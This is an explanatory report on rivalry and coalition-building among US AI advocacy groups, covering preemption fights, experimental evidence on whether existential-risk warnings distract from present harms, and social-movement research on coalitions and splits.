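# Competition among AI advocacy groups and the effect of infighting on policy outcomes

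## The groups, what they want and how they try to get it

Advocacy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States comes from movements that had little to do with one another a decade ago. Researchers who fear that AI could end human life now lobby the same congressional offices as civil rights lawyers, trade unions, parents' groups, actors and conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley. Nearly all want governments to regulate AI, but they disagree about which harm matters most, and therefore about what a law should do first. Groups form a coalition when they coordinate on a shared demand but keep separate aims. Infighting is conflict, public or private, among groups that all want more regulation of AI, so a union's quarrel with an AI company does not count.

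People have long suspected that infighting keeps these movements from getting laws passed. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described "battles among deeply divided factions" behind the public statements on AI. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued more sharply that "doomers", who worry about catastrophe, and "ethicists", who worry about harm already under way, were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other. As evidence, they pointed to the dozens of AI bills that had stalled in Congress. But a skilled industry lobby could have stalled those bills even if the two camps had been united, and Arnold and Toner acknowledged that regulating over industry objections was always going to be hard. The debate also now extends beyond these two camps.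 *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies.

### The causes and their organisations

Safety groups focus mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Existential risk means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The best known of these groups is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human performance at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would hold until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it, according to the summary in You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

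Other safety groups ask for less. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and nineteen other organisations signed a letter to the Senate. They wanted the government to set binding standards for advanced AI, independent auditors to examine the models, and Congress to leave states free to add their own rules, but their letter did not request a pause (ARI, 2026). Such demands concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

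Present-harms groups, often called the AI ethics camp, are concerned chiefly with damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The largest is the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an alliance of more than 240 organisations. Another, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), works on privacy. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) asks for independent bias audits of AI in housing, jobs, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. It also asks for a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a regulator, and a statute that secures disparate impact liability for AI. Under that doctrine, a rejected tenant has to show that the screening software disadvantaged a protected group, rather than that somebody meant to discriminate. Intent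 is close to impossible to prove when the decision came from a statistical model.

Unions care most about jobs and power in the workplace. The AFL-CIO is a federation of some 65 unions with nearly 15 million members. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for employers to negotiate over new technology, give advance notice of job cuts, and have a human review automated decisions on hiring, pay, discipline and firing. At the federation's June 2026 convention, delegates added a demand for a stronger safety net for displaced workers in the resolution *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Union leaders at the convention also opposed a moratorium on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, because building trades members earn good wages constructing them, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028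 elections* (2026).

Child-safety groups include Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, and ParentsTogether Action. They mainly target companion chatbots. They typically demand laws like California's AB 1064, a bill that would have kept companies from offering children AI systems that pose certain risks to them.

Artists want control over their work and their likeness. Many of them belong to unions, which can bargain for protections in contracts, an option most other campaigners lack. The chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, the film and television performers' union, said that every agreement it had bargained included AI protections. The terms he described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* include informed consent and fair pay for digital replicas of performers. Artists' unions and the AFL-CIO also want Congress to pass the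 NO FAKES Act, a bill against deepfakes, and to end the training of AI on copyrighted work without consent or payment.

Religious and populist conservatives came to the issue later, out of concern for the family and hostility to large technology companies. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, signed the September 2026 letter on catastrophic risk. A list of signatories announced by the Future of Life Institute includes the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has directed state agencies to work with the same institute on a form for reporting AI harms. Not all religious campaigners are on the right. The United Church of Christ's media justice ministry, for example, signed the Leadership Conference's letter.

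Campaigns with industry money behind them oppose most of these demands. One is Leading the Future, a political committee that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund. The companies' own positions vary more. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* laid out where they stood in July 2026. Nvidia's chief executive rallied other firms behind open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Meta's chief executive presented wide access as a safeguard in itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing, which safety groups also demand.

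### Preemption, and where the demands meet

Nearly every fight between these groups and the industry involves preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption matters because the states have done most of the regulating. In a letter to Congress in November 2025, the AFL-CIO (2025) counted about 40 states that had passed legislation on AI and algorithms. Preemption can be a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than Congress has, or a floor, which sets a national minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, so readers can't tell much about a bill from the word alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of one House bill, called for "floor preemption" in November 2026. Even a floor leaves open who decides whether a given state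 law is stricter.

A broad federal limit on state AI rules threatens many causes at once, which explains why its opponents are so varied. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a Demand Progress letter with more than 130 signatories, lists laws that the signatories believed a proposed three-year ban on state rules would endanger. They include Tennessee's protection for performers against unauthorised AI replicas, safety rules for driverless cars in Arkansas and Kansas, and California's transparency law for frontier models, which matters to people worried about human extinction.

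| Demand | Who asks for it | Who objects or stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Safety groups (dangerous models); civil rights groups (biased decisions) | No open split among advocates |
| Liability for harm | Civil rights groups, AFL-CIO | No open split among advocates |
| Incident reporting | Arnold and Toner, as a shared interest of both camps | No open split among advocates |
| Keeping state AI laws | Safety, civil rights, union, child-safety and artists' groups | White House, much of the industry |
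| Pause or ban on advanced AI | Future of Life Institute, Senator Bernie Sanders | Absent from the AFL-CIO's programme and ARI's joint letter |
| Preemption in return for federal protections | Some sponsors of federal bills | Demand Progress's coalition, whistleblower groups |
| Halt to data centre construction | Demand Progress, Senator Sanders | Building trades unions, head of the teachers' union |

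The groups agree less than the upper rows suggest. An audit that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not help a person wrongly rejected by hiring software, and Congress could require audits for one of these problems without the other. Arnold and Toner proposed looking for policies that each camp would support for its own reasons, such as better-staffed regulators and better methods of measuring AI risk.

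Advocates have partly taken that advice, judging by the letters they now sign. ARI signed the Leadership Conference's letter on discrimination, alongside the AFL-CIO. Common Sense Media and the consumer group Public Citizen signed the letter on catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. Signing a letter takes little effort, though, and joint letters do not show how much staff time or money each group would spend on another's cause.

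### The tools

An open letter addresses the public. Anyone the organisers accept can sign it, usually as an individual, and it is influential mainly when the signatories are famous or unexpected. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to advance beyond human control. The letter made news because the signatories worked for the companies that these tools would slow.

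Coalition letters are more practical. Organisations sign them and address them to particular lawmakers, usually about one bill or clause. In November 2025, when members of Congress were considering attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, more than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* opposing the idea. Congressional offices look at how many organisations signed a letter and whether they include unexpected allies.

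Lobbying means contacting lawmakers or their staff directly to influence a decision. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, wrote to House members about the same defence bill in the same month. She began with the size of the federation's membership, reminded them that the Senate had rejected a similar proposal 99 to 1, and cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults favoured keeping AI safety rules even if that meant slower development. Companies also lobby, with higher-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent part of July 2026 in meetings at the Capitol and the White House.

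Bill sponsorship means different things in Congress and in California. In Congress the sponsor is the member who introduces a bill, so an advocacy group with a draft bill has to find a member to sponsor it. Sanders has been the sponsor for the most sweeping demands. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Demand Progress and several allies campaign for a separate bill to halt data centre construction, as Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* records. In California an outside organisation can itself sponsor a bill, meaning that it proposes the measure, often helps draft it and rounds up support, as Common Sense Media did for AB 1064.

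Groups use election spending to influence lawmakers before they take office. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It usually spends the money on advertising, and the threat of ads can be enough to influence candidates. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (2026) carried the complaint that candidates were avoiding AI altogether "for fear of unleashing attack ads" from super PACs with AI money, though this is an opponent's interpretation of their motives. Advocates of safety regulation have begun to make threats too. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group Guardrails Action had promised "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to such regulation.

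### Three conflicts under one name

"Infighting" covers quarrels with different causes and probably different effects on policy. Some are disagreements over facts. Arnold and Toner write that many ethicists dismissed existential risk as "end-of-days hype", while many doomers treated present harms as trivial next to the catastrophe they expected. Part of that dispute is about values, but much of it is about what AI systems can do now and will soon be able to do, and evidence can change people's minds about that. The organisations that signed ARI's letter cited the AI incidents of summer 2026 as their reason for writing. Groups that disagree about facts can also still cooperate, since one that thinks extinction is a fantasy may still want independent audits.

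Groups that agree on every fact can still come into conflict over attention and money, because newspapers have limited space and foundations make a limited number of grants. Some ethicists called talk of extinction a "sleight-of-hand trick" that technology companies use to draw attention away from the damage their products already do. The accusation rests on the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. If total public concern about AI can grow, even bitter rivalry may not prevent any group from getting the laws it wants.

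Conflict over what to concede begins when somebody offers a deal. In December 2025, a group of whistleblower organisations rejected a possible deal in which they would accept preemption of state AI laws in exchange for federal protection for AI whistleblowers, which they had long wanted. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they wrote that such protection was "in no way a fair exchange", because employees have little to report unless their company has broken a law. The best-known offer of this type is the preemption deal, the proposal to accept broad preemption in return for federal safety rules on frontier models. Some groups would lose more than others under this deal. For example, a civil rights group might lose its main achievement if it gave up state laws on biased hiring, which a safety group would never have worked on.

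The unions' dispute over data centres has the same structure, although the bargaining takes place inside the labour movement. Electricians and carpenters would lose work under a moratorium, while office workers who expect AI to replace them would be worse off without one. Mills Rodrigo (2026) concluded in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that this disunity had kept the federation's leaders from siding with the 7 in 10 Americans who oppose a data centre in their area. More research on AI's capabilities would not settle the dispute, because the two groups could agree on all the findings and still want different laws.

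## Does attention to one AI risk take attention from the others?

The distraction hypothesis gives rival groups a reason to fight even when they want compatible laws. If every news story about extinction takes one away from the campaign against biased software, a civil rights group has good reason to attack the people spreading extinction warnings. If not, the attacks waste effort and may lose the group an ally. Several AI ethics researchers argued in 2023 that extinction warnings are a distraction, and politicians have argued this too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a UK House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

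When people say that attention to one AI risk takes attention from the others, some mean that a person who worries about extinction will worry less about discrimination. Others mean that editors, legislators and foundations will move space, time and money from one subject to the other. Researchers have good evidence on the first claim and much less on the second.

### Limited space for problems

The theory behind the hypothesis comes from sociology. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) asked why some harmful conditions become public causes while others, just as harmful, do not. For example, they asked why Americans paid more attention to laboratory animals than to the destruction of indigenous peoples in Latin America. They argued that public attention is scarce and that problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations,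 churches and research communities.

Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at one time. A newspaper has limited columns and reporters, a legislative committee has limited days for hearings, and a foundation has a fixed budget, much of it already promised. Individuals can give a cause only the time, money and sympathy they have left after dealing with their own troubles. Hilgartner and Bosk concluded that the number of recognised social problems depends on the capacity of these arenas rather than on the number of dangers in the world. Unless capacity grows, when one problem gains attention, one or more others tend to lose it.

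Hilgartner and Bosk also wrote that simple, dramatic stories usually win more attention than complicated ones, which favours human extinction over a flaw in tenant-screening software. But audiences tire of symbols that campaigners keep repeating, and a long run of warnings about related problems can make people less responsive to all of them. Their example was the endless warnings about carcinogens, which seemed to have persuaded part of the public that simply living causes cancer. Warnings from different AI groups could in principle make the public less responsive to all AI risks.

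Hilgartner and Bosk noted that any two problems may compete only weakly, because each takes up a small part of the total space. Under their theory, then, attention to extinction need not reduce attention to discrimination. A front-page story about rogue AI might instead replace one about housing or a foreign election. Competition is likely to be fiercer between rival definitions of the same situation, which they called a second level of competition. Deaths from drunk driving, for instance, can be defined as a problem of reckless drivers, unsafe cars or badly designed roads. AI groups compete in this way whenever an editor commissions a single article on "the dangers of AI", or when congressional leaders have time for only one AI bill.

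### How one concern might help another

The opposite view is that concerns about a technology reinforce each other. Someone who learns that companies cannot fully control their most advanced systems may become less willing to let software decide who gets a mortgage. A legislator who hires a specialist to work on one AI harm can also consult that specialist about others.

In Hilgartner and Bosk's theory, problems that grow in one arena tend to spread to the others, because journalists, legislators and campaigners watch each other for ideas. Even opponents can help keep public attention on a subject. For example, environmental groups, industry lobbyists, lawyers and regulators create work for one another, and their combined activity makes the environment a bigger public issue. Hilgartner and Bosk left it to later research to determine whether some problems directly contribute to each other's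 growth.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also uses environmental policy as a model. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate causes that eventually merged into one durable policy agenda. The comparison is encouraging for AI groups, but the paper treats it as a heuristic and not a prediction.

### What headlines did to 10,800 readers

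Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered their hypotheses and methods and ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

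One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability, defined as how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question combined two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

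The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The test of distraction depends on this effect, because headlines that people didn't absorb would be unlikely to distract them. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, which should be negative if the distraction hypothesis is correct.

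| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

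A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the adjusted figures account for the many hypotheses tested. By that standard, only the effect in the first row is clear. Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, contrary to the distraction hypothesis.

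Studies 2 and 3 gave different results for the sixth row. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people, had each of them rate every statement instead of one per category, and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Study 3 is the better measurement, although it was not an exact repeat because half of Study 2's participants were British. Hoes and Gilardi described these results more carefully in their text than in their title, writing that they did not find "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

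Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally on impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The qualifier "automatically" is warranted, because reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than years of news coverage.

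Another weakness of the ratings is that a participant can give every harm nine out of ten, whereas paying attention to one thing means neglecting another. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and petition signatures in the earlier studies, but they based their conclusion on the three ratings. Their participants also answered in 2024, when most people thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. By September 2026, the organisations writing to the Senate could point to real incidents from that summer, and people who find catastrophe plausible might divide their worry among AI risks differently.

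A much smaller survey of 82 students had similar results. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who answered questions about safety first expressed more support for policies against bias. The sample is too small to add much to the larger experiments, and the correlation may only mean that some people worry more in general.

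### Newsrooms, legislatures and foundations

A front page has room for only a few stories, so an editor may leave out one about biased hiring software even if readers are as concerned about the problem as before. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines their participants saw, so their experiments could not show which headlines editors would have chosen. They also could not show what a committee chair would drop from a crowded hearing schedule or which application a foundation would reject.

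Research on the COVID-19 pandemic shows that public attention to a risk can fall sharply while concern about it barely changes. Psychologists have a hypothesis similar to the distraction hypothesis, called the "finite pool of worry", which predicts that concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of UK tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent. That drop in attention would still have hurt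 a campaign group that needs press coverage.

Some institutions, though, expanded their attention to make room for COVID-19 rather than simply swapping old problems for the new one. In *The rise and fall of global health issues*, Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021) applied Hilgartner and Bosk's theory to the pandemic, comparing 2019 with 2020 in five arenas: international aid, the drug industry, scientific research, news media and civil society. Attention to COVID-19 rose sharply in all five, most of all in the news. Changes in measures of priority for HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease ranged from a 21 percent fall to a 41 percent rise. These three diseases had established researchers and funders, and Smith and colleagues allowed that COVID-19 might have displaced other issues.

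Other work does find that one worry displaces another. In *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, people surveyed in 2022 saw less health risk in air pollution than those surveyed in 2018 and 2019. However, the two surveys reached different people, and the researchers had switched from face-to-face interviews to online forms. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's worries, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

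The closest thing to such a shock in AI came in spring 2023, when warnings of extinction filled the news. Policymakers still addressed present harms afterwards. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of existential harm would divert money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". In the same year, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference.

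The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with present harms. That may be right, but a two-day summit has time for only a few sessions, so those on existential risk left less room for present harms.

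Foundations also continued to fund work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on these harms, although they set no timetable.

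Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring of 2023, and prominent critics of extinction talk gained Twitter followers faster than before. With general interest in AI held constant, searches for existential risk had no detectable effect on searches for most present-harm topics. But for each standard deviation increase in searches for existential risk, searches for copyright were about 0.3 standard deviations lower, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were higher by the same amount.

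This evidence cannot settle the question, because ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI issues at once. A group whose budget doubled might have tripled it if there had been no extinction warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so awards made in August 2023 may reflect what their staff thought the previous winter. And a bill on deepfakes is weak evidence of attention if no committee ever considers it. Still, the record makes it hard to believe the most extreme version of the claim, that present-harms groups lose their funders and their audience within months.

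Critics also confuse causes when they argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies by increasing hype and investment, and so draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of this argument and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry about existential risk. The paper grants that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. In that case the executives would be at fault, and attacking safety groups would not fix the problem.

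Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought events had not borne out the predicted effect on either individual opinion or the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the two camps had often benefited from each other since the 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's interpretation, but it deserves some weight because it goes against his earlier position.

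### Which warnings move people to act

Existential warnings may also be too weak to draw much public attention away from other AI risks. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes respondents choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require.

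Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so a campaigner could expect almost any wording on that theme to work. Jobs may be a less useful theme than its ranking suggests, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their work but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

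Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological reasons for doubting that extinction messages mobilise people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas a parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

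They supported the argument with search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

The ranking is stronger evidence than the explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct experimental evidence of these psychological effects for AI, and that search data are volatile. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction, and a theme that comes last in a forced ranking may still persuade people who hear it alone. Respondents said which messages would move them, but nobody checked whether they later signed anything or called anyone.

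The authors also have a stake in the answer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to reach the public about AI risk, and a third works for the communications agency Blue State. Their paper recommends more of the kind of work they do. They are already alarmed by existential risk, and they hope that anger over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the chance of catastrophe. They concede that a campaign built on that anger could stall after winning age limits for chatbots.

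If safety groups follow this advice, they would campaign on the same issues as unions and child-safety groups, and could either help those groups or compete with them for attention. Civil rights groups might lose more attention to popular stories about children than to unpopular ones about extinction, given how poorly the inequality messages did. For now, though, the main competition for attention may come from issues other than AI. In a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

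### What remains of the hypothesis

There is strong evidence against the distraction hypothesis as it applies to individual opinion. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, Americans and Britons who read a few warnings about extinction in 2024 did not reliably become less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, interprets the result the same way but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. It discusses the result alongside Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

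Newer surveys have so far added more evidence about views on existential risk than about whether it draws attention from other AI risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before and after the event, respondents were asked how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were, and how much priority they gave to preventing one. A similar survey could test for distraction by asking the audience to divide a fixed budget among several AI harms.

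Other versions of the claim that AI risks compete for attention have been tested little or not at all. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether existential warnings draw attention away from immediate harms, but some safety advocates make the reverse complaint, that everyday harms crowd out extinction. In the survey of 82 students, those who answered questions about bias first were no less concerned about safety, but the sample was very small. Hoes and Gilardi also grouped bias, misinformation and job loss together as immediate harms, so their results cannot show whether these compete with each other. Testing whether risks compete for attention within institutions, which matters most for legislation, would require the kind of data that Hilgartner and Bosk called for in 1988: the share of coverage, hearing time and grant money that each problem receives each year. Shares are needed as well as totals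 because, when overall spending and coverage on AI are growing, a cause can receive more of both while its share shrinks.

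## What research on lobbying and social movements says about coalitions and splits

Groups that compete for attention and money often lobby together. Sociologists and political scientists have studied for decades when rivals cooperate and whether cooperating gets them the laws they want. The studies below deal with civil rights, climate change, animal welfare and many routine fights over bills and regulations, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. They also support the case for unity less firmly than most campaigners would expect.

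### Why groups join coalitions, and why they stay out

A coalition lets groups pool their resources. One group may employ lawyers while another has many members who will write to Congress, and neither could cheaply duplicate what the other has.

A coalition may gain more from the signal it sends than from pooling staff and money. Lawmakers can't easily tell how much support a proposal has, so it is informative when groups that normally disagree ask for the same thing. Junk (2019) wrote in *When Diversity Works* that an alliance of "strange bedfellows", such as business associations and campaigning charities, can show policymakers that different interests have reached a consensus. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that member groups may put more into a coalition with partisans on both sides if they take this mix as a sign that it will win.

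But a coalition can demand only what all its members will accept, which may be much less than any of them wants. Somebody has to run the meetings and draft the letters, and every member is tempted to leave that work to the others. Unlikely partners can also embarrass a group in front of its supporters. A civil rights organisation that signs a letter with a right-wing broadcaster may have to explain itself to its donors.

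The classic account of why movements quarrel focuses on competition for donors. Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, borrowed from economics and treated organisations with similar goals as an industry, like firms that sell similar products. Such organisations have reason to cooperate because they want the same things, but they also draw on the same pool of supporters. Zald and McCarthy therefore predicted that conflict would grow when money became scarce. Their example was a dispute between the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its former legal arm, the Legal Defense Fund. The two separated in 1957, but for 22 years donors kept confusing them and sending money to the wrong one. The NAACP did not try to stop the Fund from using its initials until the late 1970s, when donations to civil rights organisations were falling.

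Zald and McCarthy expected conflict between groups when a foundation picks one proposal from many, and cooperation when it gives grants to coalitions. They also expected publicly known grants to cause resentment, with groups that fail to get the money attacking the legitimacy of those that do. They illustrated these hypotheses with cases but did not test them.

Two groups with the same goal can avoid a fight by specialising. If one sues and the other lobbies, a donor has a reason to give to both. Specialists can also help one another. NAACP lawyers defended members of the Congress of Racial Equality who were arrested during the Freedom Rides, protests against segregated buses in the South.

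*Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries* (King and Soule, 2008) tested part of this theory on the peace, women's and environmental movements. The study found that competition pushed organisations to specialise in narrower goals and tactics, but that specialists were less likely to survive unless a few large organisations dominated the movement. This is probably because large general-purpose organisations leave gaps for small ones to fill. A new group in a crowded field therefore has to be distinctive to attract money, even though being distinctive puts its survival at risk.

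According to AcaWiki's summary, King and Soule's study used *New York Times* reports of protests between 1960 and 1986 and covered groups active in New York State. Organisations that lobbied without protesting would not appear in the data. Much AI advocacy consists of letters and meetings, so the result may not apply well to it.

A group that broadens its demands to attract more people runs a different risk, which is that the new members will leave when it acts on its original cause. In the early 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union, which had concentrated on free speech cases, took up the Vietnam War, the fight against the Nixon administration and women's rights. Tens of thousands of people joined. Many of them had little attachment to the original cause, and when the ACLU defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, membership renewals fell drastically. A coalition of AI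 groups could lose members in the same way if it attracted them with one issue and then had to take a stand on another.

Zald and McCarthy thought that groups ally more easily when they face a clear and vigorous opponent, because the need for a common defence outweighs their ideological differences. The varied opposition to preemption fits this theory well, but the theory gives less reason to expect the same groups to stay together to write a federal law of their own.

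### What happens to movements that split

Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2018), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, describe infighting as the forerunner of factionalism, but add that disagreement alone does not make a split inevitable. The distinction matters here because the best-known evidence concerns organisations that did split.

The sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) examined 53 protest organisations, randomly selected from the hundreds that existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Gamson counted an organisation as successful if it won most or all of the new advantages it sought. By that standard, 49 percent succeeded (Fuller 2005, *What Works?*). Organisations with internal schisms succeeded less often, a result that Frey and colleagues confirmed when they reanalysed the data in 1992. The usual explanation is that factions compete for the same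 resources and fight each other more than they fight their opponents.

Gamson's finding has several possible explanations, though it is often taken as proof that division is fatal. Failure could cause division, since an organisation that is already losing has more to quarrel about, such as whom to blame and what to try next. An organisation's structure could also affect both its unity and its success. According to Kretschmer, Gamson found that centralised organisations with a clear hierarchy were best at avoiding schism. If a strong central office also makes an organisation better at bargaining, centralised groups would win more often even if schisms did no damage.

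Gamson was also studying splits within single organisations. Safety groups and present-harms groups never belonged to the same organisation, so they had no shared treasury or membership to divide. The union movement is closer to Gamson's cases because its dispute over data centres is within one federation.

Even a real split can be harmless. Friends of the Earth began when some of the Sierra Club's leaders lost a series of arguments about tactics and left. The Sierra Club lent the new organisation its mailing list, and the two later campaigned together. Zald and McCarthy contrasted this with the bitter conflict between the Black Muslims and the organisation that Malcolm X founded after leaving them. They attributed the difference to how much each organisation demanded of its members and how many ties it had outside the movement. Someone can easily belong to two environmental groups, but anyone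 Malcolm X recruited was lost to the Black Muslims. Most AI groups resemble the environmental ones, since people can donate to several.

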